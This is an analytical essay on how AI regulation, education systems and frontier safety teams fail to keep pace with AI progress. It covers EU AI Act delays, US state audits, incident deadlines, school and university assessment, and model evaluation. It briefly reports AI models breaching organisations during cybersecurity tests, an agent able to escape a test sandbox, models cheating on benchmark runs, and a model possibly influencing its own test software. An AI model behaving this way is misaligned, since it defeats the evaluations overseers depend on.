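The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust. Harmonised standards are supposed to specify which tests a company must run and what counts as a pass. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding duty. Without one, the company has to interpret the duty itself and defend that interpretation if an inspector disagrees.

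In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and some member states were also late in choosing the authorities to enforce the law or the organisations to check products. The European Union concluded in the Omnibus that complying had become a heavier burden than expected, and that keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 would have raised costs without good reason.

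The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The delay was predictable. The ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management took four to five years, as Chris Meserole complained in ITU's report. At that pace, a standard begun when the Commission published its draft in April 2021 would have appeared between April 2025 and April 2026. CEN and CENELEC got about two years to write theirs. One standard is a small sample, but lawmakers had little evidence that the new standards would take half the time.

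A faster committee might not have produced better standards, because companies may be unable to use a standard they had no say in. A standard's content also affects how long it stays useful. Some standards describe how an organisation should manage AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which Liu classes among the instruments that cover a firm's internal processes. Rules about who signs off a risk assessment can stay useful through several generations of models. A standard that specifies a test and a pass mark gives more information about a particular system but goes out of date sooner.

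### Objections to the delay

Job and loan applicants will wait sixteen more months for protections that legislators had already agreed they needed. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow 5.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, or 16-fold if it doubles every four months. The duties may therefore eventually cover systems quite different from those for which CEN and CENELEC started writing standards in 2023.

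Legislators adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it postponed. Companies that had already paid for testing and documentation complain that they gained little, while competitors that waited in the hope of a delay saved the money. Other companies may conclude that the next deadline will move too.

If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Makers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives makers a reason to launch early and to put off safety improvements that would significantly change the design, because such a change brings in all the duties at once. The best argument for the exemption is that requiring a full check of every old system would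 probably overwhelm the few organisations able to do it.

The European Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Companies would then not have had to comply before they had instructions. But nobody could have known the start date in advance, and companies that opposed the rules would have had a reason to slow down the standards committees. The final law sets fixed dates and only urges the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready.

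Some of the new dates leave little time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to explain how companies should plan their monitoring of high-risk systems after sale, three months before the first companies must do so. Organisations that check products under other safety laws may also assess high-risk AI from July 2026 to January 2028. That permission ends six months before the duties for those products begin, and organisations that want to continue must be designated under the AI Act itself.

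The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the Commission still has to add AI requirements to it, and those need not apply until August 2028. A factory robot that meets every requirement in January 2027 could therefore face a second set of rules 18 months later.

### Annual audits and seven-week releases

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on frontier developers, and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

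Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks apart in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, it would release about seven Sol versions between audits. Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 in roughly six months, a rate of about four a year. These rates are based on only a few releases and leave out each company's other models. If OpenAI also updated its Terra and Luna lines every seven weeks, it would release about 22 versions between audits.

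An audit certificate read on a random day is six months old on average. A supplier that releases a new version every seven weeks will have released three or four since the certificate was issued. Waiting for the auditor's final report would make the evidence even older.

Illinois ties one check to deployment rather than to the calendar. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. But the developer writes the report itself, and it may have to judge whether a modification is substantial. A series of small changes could add up to a large one without any of them requiring a report.

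Another option is to audit every release. If a developer released a new version every seven weeks and each audit took eight, a single team auditing the versions in turn would fall another week behind with each one. The developer would have to either wait for approval or pay for several audit teams at once, and experienced auditors are probably scarce.

### Compliant and exposed

Suppose a developer publishes a framework in January that promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons and to protect its model files from theft. In April, it trains an agent that can break out of a test environment. The framework does not mention this danger, and its next yearly update is not due until the following January. The company passes its audit because it can show that it ran every promised test and lost no files, even though it had no plan for the most serious problem of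 the year.

An audit compares what a company did with what it was required to do. Neither the law nor the framework included the new danger, so the auditor has not made a mistake. A good auditor might mention the danger anyway, but a company under commercial pressure will probably deal first with the findings that could lead to a penalty.

The same can happen to a company that only buys AI. Suppose an auditor checks 300 decisions in January and approves an insurer's use of a model to sort claims. In March the supplier adds a safety filter that sends some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 returned. The insurer's documents are still accurate and its staff still follow the approved procedure, but the quality of the decisions has changed. Nobody has to check them again until the certificate expires the next January.

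The share of a company's current AI that auditors have examined is a more useful sign than whether its compliance officer has any overdue items. If an insurer runs ten AI tools and the suppliers have replaced the models behind seven of them since the audit, the audit certificate applies to only three of the tools now in use.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Incident reports can tell a regulator about a new danger between audits. The laws give companies very different amounts of time.

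| Law | Deadline for the report | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027, in practice |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
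| New York | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2027 |

The first row starts late because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" more precisely. A developer that signed it should send a first report within two days of a model seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and fifteen days of other serious harm.

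Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on California's and New York's. Illinois chose New York's three-day reporting deadline over California's fifteen-day one. Federal agencies have three days to repair the worst software flaws, so a report that arrived on the last day California allows could describe an attack that the agencies should have prevented twelve days earlier.

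The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, but Anthropic didn't disclose the breaches until 30 July. A developer that discovers an April incident in late July and reports it the next day meets the deadline under every law in the table.

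Many incidents also fall outside the definitions. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody may not meet that condition, although other parts of the definition could still apply. Lawmakers had a reason to set a high bar, since an office that receives a report of every odd output would soon have a backlog. But a narrow definition leaves out near misses, which are often the earliest evidence of a new capability.

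### The Commission's first requests for information

Before August 2026, the EU depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model, which only the UK's AI Security Institute had been able to test directly. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its cybersecurity models.

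On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Both dates are within four weeks of the Commission gaining these powers and within about seven weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face.

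One group of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. The duty to publish one had applied to new models for a year, but without enforcement it had evidently achieved little with these companies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to Constantin's summary of that report, which The Next Web could not verify independently, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. The office could then demand more, a power it did not have in May.

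Lawyers describe these requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because, under the AI Act's separate procedure for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with a request, so the first requests carried legal weight despite their title.

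They are still only a preliminary step. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which takes specialists. The office added 38 people for the start of enforcement, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 40 people working on safety out of 140 staff, while The New Indian Express puts the total at about 125. Benifei considers this staffing nowhere near enough for the risks.

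Some of the office's own deadlines are long too. If a national authority asks it to act on an AI system, it has up to four months to say whether it will. By some published estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete would double in that time. The EU can also fail to get timely access to a model for reasons outside its own law. For example, US export controls contributed to a delay of months before it could test Mythos.

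The Commission could nevertheless start on general-purpose models in August because the duties for them are broad. A developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, and an official can ask how it did so without waiting for CEN and CENELEC to agree on a test. The code of practice gives developers and officials more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta did not, and X accepted only the safety and security chapter.

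### The case for stable rules

A regulator could match the pace of AI by rewriting its rules with every new model, but companies could not keep up with the changes. Carvão and colleagues point out that regulation can make a fast-changing sector predictable enough for long-term investment, and that common standards can enlarge a market. A medical device maker may need years to design a product, run trials and obtain approval. It can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that may change before the trials end.

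Stability also protects people who have little to do with investment. A rejected job applicant who goes to court needs to show which duty the employer had on the day of the rejection, and a company facing a fine is entitled to know which duty it had. The Commission therefore has a strong reason to be careful with the testing exemption. If it stretches the law to cover tests that companies reasonably thought were exempt, a court may side with the companies, and the next developer will still not know what the rule is. An amendment would take longer but would make the rule clear.

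The Omnibus is harder to defend on grounds of predictability, because it changed the most important date in the law less than a month before that date. The American states have arguably done better on this. California, New York and Illinois passed laws so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard, so a developer can build one compliance programme for all three. The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, which Skadden says gives companies time to fit them into that programme. However, if the similar laws contain the same mistake, three legislatures would have to correct it.

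The arguments for stability apply much more to duties than to numerical thresholds. A duty to assess serious risks before release can stay the same for decades, while the 10^25 threshold may need to change within a few years. The AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission adjust the threshold without reopening the whole law. The drawback is that the Commission can also loosen the threshold quickly under pressure from affected companies.

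## Schools and universities

England will take more than four years to go from commissioning a curriculum review to teaching the new curriculum, and about seven to reach the first exams. By comparison, the EU took three years and four months to turn its draft AI Act into law.

### England's timetable and the cycles around it

The government commissioned the review in July 2024 and received the final report in November 2025, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025). The Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026), a consultation on the draft curriculum, closes in February 2027. The exam dates below come from Media Drum World's *Spelling tests for 11-year-olds to go and GCSEs cut by three hours* (2026). (GCSEs are the exams most pupils in England take at 16.)

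| Date | Step | Months since the commission |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The government commissions the review | 0 |
| November 2025 | The review panel publishes its final report | 16 |
| November 2026 | Consultation on the draft curriculum opens | 28 |
| Summer 2027 | The government plans to publish the final version | About 36 |
| September 2028 | Schools start teaching it | 50 |
| September 2029 | Schools start teaching the first updated GCSEs | 62 |
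| Summer 2031 | Pupils sit those GCSEs | About 83 |

The pupils who will sit the first updated GCSEs are now in their first year of secondary school. A-levels, on which universities base most offers, will change later. The exam board AQA expects teaching of the first new ones to begin in 2031 (*Our response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review*). A student who sits one of these A-levels in 2033 and goes straight on to a three-year degree will graduate in 2036.

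The process is already behind schedule. In June 2026 the education minister, Georgia Gould, promised a consultation in September and a final curriculum the next spring, in a written answer to Parliament (*Curriculum*, 2026). The consultation opened at the end of November and publication of the final curriculum moved to the summer, but the first day of teaching stayed the same. Schools therefore lose about one of the four terms planned for preparation.

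Universities can move faster, though their cycles also overlap. McIntosh's *Times Higher Education* article, *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, gives the example of a working group that spends 14 months on an assessment policy. Outside approval can take longer. To have a programme reviewed by ABET, the main accreditor of engineering degrees, a US university applies in January, submits a self-study in the summer, hosts a review visit in the autumn and gets a decision the following summer. The next full review may be six years away.

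| Cycle | Usual length |
|---|---|
| Rules for one university course | One term |
| Postgraduate teacher training in England | One academic year |
| University assessment policy | 14 months in McIntosh's example |
| ABET review, from application to decision | About 18 months |
| Bachelor's degree in England | Three years |
| England's national curriculum | More than a decade between revisions |

A delay in one cycle can hold up another. The government wants new GCSEs in vocational subjects that may include data and AI (FE News, *New Vocational GCSEs in AI, Engineering and Healthcare lead first Curriculum Overhaul*), but schools cannot offer them without teachers. In 2024/25, England met only 37% of its recruitment target for trainee computer science teachers, although forecasters expected it to reach 79% the next year (The Independent, *Government’s potential AI qualification ‘may face teacher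 shortage challenges’*). The head of the teaching union NASUWT has asked who will teach the new subjects (ITPro, *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*).

### Students who started in autumn 2023

Most students who began a three-year degree in England in autumn 2023 had to apply by late January that year, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lecturers had designed most of these students' courses before ChatGPT existed.

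AI could pass some university exams by 2024. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to unsupervised exams in five psychology modules at a British university. Markers did not detect 94% of the submissions. The AI submissions scored on average half a grade boundary higher than real students' work, though real students did better in a final-year module.

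That advantage may not have lasted until students who entered in 2023 reached their own final year. By a few months before they graduated, the leading models' time horizon, as measured by METR, had grown from about four minutes to about 12 hours. A dissertation takes months, but by then a student could hand many parts of it to a model.

A working group like McIntosh's that first met in October 2023 would have finished in December 2024. If the university changed its assessment rules only between academic years, the policy would first have applied in September 2025. These students would have spent two of their three years under the old rules, and the new rules would have been based largely on evidence about models from 2023 and 2024.

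Students took up generative AI without waiting for a policy. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share of UK undergraduates using it for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% between the survey's first and second years. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) put the share at 94% by December 2025, based on a survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates. Each survey questioned a new sample, so the figures do not follow the same individuals.

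### Assessment: student use, detectors and supervised exams

The most common uses in Freeman's survey were explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas, which many lecturers allow, so the 94% figure is not a measure of cheating. Because it is already close to 100%, it can no longer show whether students are handing over more of their work to AI each year.

Universities have responded to AI. In the 2026 HEPI survey, 65% of students said that assessment had changed significantly because of it, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students*. At Durham, the chair of the philosophy examiners resigned around the end of May 2026. Writing in The Spectator Australia (2026), the chair claimed that lazy students use professional versions of chatbots to get first-class results, and blamed vice-chancellors for not acting.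 This is one examiner's opinion, but it concerns the purpose of degree classifications, which is to show employers who did good work.

OpenAI released software to detect AI-written text in January 2023, when such tools looked like a quick solution, but withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. By the company's own figures, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If AI had written 100 of 1,000 essays, a detector with those rates would flag 26 of them along with 81 human-written ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

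Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to universities, claimed a false-positive rate below 1% for its AI-writing detector. Vanderbilt University calculated that even a 1% rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it processed in 2022, and switched the detector off in August 2023. At that rate, a student who submits 30 essays during a degree has a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

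In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but few of those by American schoolchildren. A university that relied on these tools would have falsely accused its foreign students far more often than its American ones.

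Some detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial product made almost no errors on medium and long passages. But a detector still gives a disciplinary panel weaker evidence than a plagiarism check, which provides the copied text so that the student can see it and respond. Detectors also can't establish whether a student who wrote every sentence got the argument from a chatbot.

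Many lecturers have gone back to watching students work. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use in exams, had risen by more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University and by 80% over two years at the University of California, Berkeley. Oral exams are another option. In *AI versus the universities*, Taylor quotes a lecturer at a further education college who returns work that is clearly AI-generated, although it still counts as completed. Some students who submit such work then fail their oral assessments.

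Supervised exams also have drawbacks. They reward students who think quickly under pressure, and can't easily test whether someone can carry out a project over several weeks. In England, pupils can sit up to 30 hours of GCSE exams. The education secretary wants to cut about three hours for the average pupil and make assessment in subjects such as computing more practical. In government figures cited by Media Drum World, 65% of secondary teachers and leaders said that exam anxiety had kept 16-year-olds out of school. Supervised practical work would serve both aims, but projects that pupils finish at home would bring back the problem of pupils using AI to do the work.

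### Course content and entry-level jobs

Even when students don't cheat, an exam can test a skill that employers no longer pay beginners for. Students in a web-development module approved in 2022 might have spent most of a term on standard pages and database queries, which current models can produce in minutes. Students may still need to write such code by hand to learn how to check it, but they will find it harder to get paid work with that skill alone.

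The best-known evidence that such a change is already affecting graduates comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, the economists found that the falls were concentrated where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement of workers but put employment of young people in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

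Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause, or that its effects are so large. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

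These results are partly compatible with the Stanford finding. A fall in employment among young people in a few occupations may hardly change the national mix of occupations, and the Danish data ended in 2024. A stronger objection to the Stanford finding is that US interest rates began rising in 2022, after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford method controls for shocks that affect everyone in a firm equally, but a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it cuts other jobs.

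A department has to decide what to teach before economists agree on what caused the fall in jobs. If interest rates caused most of it, the jobs may return and the course needs little change. If AI caused it, dropping basic programming could still be a mistake, because employers that want fewer beginners will still need experienced people who can tell when a model's code is wrong. The Stanford figures are a better reason to tell applicants about the risk than to remove any particular topic.

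### Staff and tools the university did not provide

McIntosh writes that 56% of US higher education staff use AI tools that their institutions have not provided, evaluated or sanctioned. The figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, an autumn 2025 survey with 1,960 responses by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in universities. EDUCAUSE asked only about tools "not provided" by the institution. The 56% does not measure rule-breaking, because it would include a lecturer who used a free chatbot that the university's guidance allowed.

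EDUCAUSE infers from the same survey that many institutions have no policy on using AI for work. Of the respondents, 94% had used AI for work in the past six months, but 46% knew of no policy on it. Among executives, who would normally approve such a policy, 38% knew of none, as did 30% of cybersecurity and privacy staff. Yet 92% of respondents reported that their institution had an AI strategy, which suggests that a university can have a strategy and still leave a lecturer without an answer about a particular tool.

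McIntosh argues that staff turn to outside tools because approved ones don't exist or can't do the job. The survey supports the second explanation better, since only 10% said their institution provided none of the AI tools they wanted. The risks depend on what people put into the tools. Some 63% of faculty had used AI to create learning activities or assessments, and a lecturer who pastes next month's exam into a personal account may not know how long the supplier keeps it.

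A university also can't plan for the loss of a tool it doesn't know about. According to McIntosh, most universities did not know which courses relied on Fable 5 when Anthropic took it offline in June 2026.

### The three-clock problem

McIntosh describes universities as having three "clocks". AI development moves in weeks, so an assignment that is hard to complete with AI one semester may not be the next. The institution moves at the pace of committee meetings, semesters and purchasing rounds. Practitioners (lecturers and professional staff) decide every day whether to use the latest tool, mostly before the institution has reached a view.

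He claims that nobody can synchronise the pace of committees, staff and AI developers. Faster committees would give up the deliberation that makes their decisions legitimate. Banning staff from trying new tools would deprive the university of its most honest information about what is happening, and developers will not slow down for a working group. HEPI's *Tempo conflict at the heart of AI in higher education* (2026), an essay from a UK think tank, adds that the speed a university chooses also determines who gains and loses. For instance, a hasty ban on take-home work could hurt students who cope badly with exams, while a late ban favours those who can pay for the best models.

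McIntosh proposes giving one person or a small team the job of following AI developments and staff practice, with a standing right to inform committees. Each committee would decide in advance what it must be told about. It could reject the advice but would have to consider it before deciding, as already happens with legal advice on a university paper. The role McIntosh recommends is close to his own, as he is a "learning futurist" at RMIT University and holds an AI fellowship from Google.

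The claim that AI and institutions will always change at different speeds is convincing, but institutions could still move faster than they do now. A 14-month working group may meet once a month for two hours. Meeting every fortnight instead would take about half as long without removing any discussion, provided that members could find the time and still consult their departments. McIntosh's role would mainly shorten the time it takes to notice a change. If a university takes two months to notice a change and another 14 to decide what to do, even noticing it instantly would cut the total by only an eighth.

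Not every university decision needs to keep pace with AI. A history degree can keep its reading list for years while its lecturers change the conditions for essays each term. The serious problem arises when a university sends both kinds of change through the same committee.

### Trials of learning with AI

In a survey by Elon University and the US college association AAC&U (2026), 95% of faculty expected AI to increase students' overreliance on it, and 90% worried about critical thinking. Randomised trials are better evidence than opinions, and their results depend heavily on how the AI tool behaves.

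*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. After a maths lesson, classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutor version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers, or no AI. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
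|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both AI groups were doing very well. The chatbot users themselves did not realise they had learned less. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* mentions a case study with a similar pattern, in which medical students who relied on AI without human feedback did worst but felt most confident.

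In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home from the tutor and another in a well-run class. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent less time on the lesson. The researchers had built the tutor to guide students through one step at a time. They tested only two lessons and measured learning straight afterwards, so the trial does not show how much students remembered at the end of the year.

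Both trials took place in the 2023–24 academic year and appeared in journals in 2025, by which time students had newer models. The difference between a tool that supplies answers and one that makes pupils work them out will probably hold for models after GPT-4, but the size of the gains may change.

### Responses by speed and cost

| Response | Time before it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
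| New rules for each course every term | Weeks | Staff time each term | Students face many different rules, and staff can't check unsupervised work |
| Short staff training | Weeks | Teaching and research time | It goes out of date |
| Changing assessment before content | One term to one year | Rooms, supervisors and examiners | It can disadvantage anxious or disabled students |
| Modular syllabus | A year or more to set up, then about a term for each new module | Repeated approval and new materials | National exams need the same content everywhere |

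Course rules are the fastest to change, and staff who design assessments want to choose when to use AI, according to EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Learning Assessment*. If each chooses differently, a student taking five courses may have to follow five policies. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* concludes that students are asking for clarity, not less rigour. A university could let lecturers choose from three or four standard rules and require each assignment to state which one applies.

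Training takes little time per person but a lot across an institution. Two half-days a year for 2,000 employees take 2,000 working days, or about nine full-time posts. EDUCAUSE found that 80% of staff whose institutions were improving their skills said the institution encouraged them to learn on their own. This costs less but leaves out people with no spare time. Schools have less time for training than universities. Schools Week's *Phase curriculum reform and test SEND alignment* reports that the Teaching Commission has proposed three extra training days in England to prepare for the new curriculum.

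Students can learn the basics of AI in a short course. The University of Johannesburg requires every student to pass a free one before graduating, according to The PIE News. A university can add such a course without revising each degree, but the course will not teach accounting students how AI is changing accounting.

Changing assessment first costs more but deals with the most urgent problem. The University of Sydney, for example, divides assessments into supervised ones, which check what students can do themselves, and open ones, in which they may use AI. A department with 200 students that adds a 20-minute oral exam with two examiners needs about 133 hours of staff time, some of which it can recover by marking fewer essays. Course content can stay as it is until the department decides what graduates still need.

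A modular syllabus lets a university department replace a topic without seeking approval for the whole degree. This is harder in schools, because pupils across the country have to sit comparable exams and teachers need notice of changes. But an exam board could keep most of a computing GCSE fixed for years and publish a small new section on current AI each year, if schools got the materials early enough.

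### The case for teaching lasting knowledge

England's Curriculum and Assessment Review responded to demands for a more current curriculum by calling subject knowledge in science, maths, the humanities, languages and the arts "the best investment" for preparing young people, even with AI on the way. It also recommends that the curriculum adapt, with more attention to digital and media literacy. ASCL, a union for school leaders, argues in *Building Block 1* for a relatively stable curriculum that a broad group reviews about every ten years.

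The Turkish trial gives this view some support. Pupils who let a chatbot do the maths had less knowledge of their own to draw on once it was taken away. A person who can't do the maths will also struggle to notice when the chatbot gets it wrong. A school that rewrote its lessons for each new model would spend teaching time on menus and prompting tricks that pupils might not need the following year.

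Much of England's new AI content avoids that mistake. Pupils will learn to recognise bias and to understand how algorithms and AI-generated content shape what they see, according to the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul to “equip young people for their fast-changing future”* (2026). Most of this could still be worth knowing in 2031, whereas a GCSE unit about a particular product probably would not be.

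The argument for teaching lasting knowledge is weaker for vocational courses, whose students expect to use current tools in their first job. It also does not settle how to assess students on any course. A teacher can keep the same Shakespeare play for thirty years, but an unsupervised essay on it stopped being reliable evidence of a pupil's reading in 2023. Schools therefore have to change how they use such essays, and they can do that long before the new GCSEs arrive.

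## Safety teams with more work than they can review

Safety teams at frontier developers can no longer rely on some of their tests because new models pass them, much as schools can no longer rely on the unsupervised essay. They also have less time to examine each model, and more strange behaviour than they can investigate.

### Between training and release

When training ends, nobody knows exactly what a new model can do. A safety team has to find out before customers start using it.

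| Step | What the team does | Why better models make it slower |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network | Harder tests take longer to write and run |
| Behaviour | Tries to make the model misbehave, and reads the record of what it did | Agents work for hours and leave long logs |
| Safeguards | Builds filters and monitors, then tries to defeat them | There are more abilities to guard |
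| Outside testing | Gives independent evaluators access and answers their questions | Few evaluators can do the work |
| Decision | Compares the results with the company's safety framework and writes a public report | Unclear results need more discussion |

The framework sets out which abilities require extra protection before release. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The public report is called a system card. Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a model into misbehaving, and testers usually do it in a sandbox, a closed environment the model is not supposed to leave. Senior managers normally make the final decision on release after hearing the team's advice.

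Since the incidents of 2026, safety teams also have to watch experimental models during training and testing.

### When a model passes every test

Anthropic stated in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track the progress of its models. It has said the same of later models.

A full score is a problem because developers mostly use these tests to rule a danger out. A model that can't break into a simple practice network almost certainly can't break into a bank, but if it does break into the practice network, the testers have learned very little about whether it could break into a bank. Two models with full scores may also differ greatly in ability, just as an accountant and a professor of mathematics could both get full marks in a primary school maths test.

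METR had a similar problem with the 228 tasks it used before its November update. Only five of them take a skilled person 16 hours or more, and METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. Even a perfect result on five tasks is weak evidence, because a model that succeeds on 55% of such tasks would pass all five about one time in twenty.

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 18 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. No one could tell from these figures whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

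A developer can respond by assuming the worst. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards, including filters, as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. This is a sensible default, but the filters also block some harmless requests, and the team has to build and maintain them for a danger that may not exist.

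Developers can also fall back on judgement. To decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff, and none thought it could do so within three months. They used the model every day and probably knew its weaknesses better than any benchmark could show. But the group was small, and their employer wanted to release the model.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but the cost grows with the models' abilities if professionals have to do each task so it can be timed, as they do for METR. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks and three attempts at each. If each attempt takes 16 hours, the professionals work 2,400 hours. If each takes 160 hours, they work 24,000 hours, or about 14 years for one person. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, models would go from the shorter tasks to the longer ones in just over 13 months.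 An evaluator with a fixed budget can therefore afford fewer and fewer tasks that are hard enough to test the latest models.

### Less time for each model

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months previously. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and one of its testers told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

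Automation helps with some of the work. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of missing the behaviour, and a test of 30,000 runs has a 5% chance. A company with enough computers can run the larger test in the same number of days. But it can only automate tests somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester's example suggests that people sometimes need weeks with a model before they think of the right test.

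In 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to repair the software that tests it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could have influenced its own test results this way.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 after three and a half years, has given the most detailed account from inside the company. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is necessary.

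Twelve launches in 42 months is an average of one every three and a half months. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was releasing versions of Sol seven weeks apart. If it had tested each of them for six months, as it did GPT-4, three more versions would have been ready before it had finished testing the first. Small updates need less testing than a new model, so this comparison exaggerates the problem, but a team working at this pace still has little time between launches to improve its methods.

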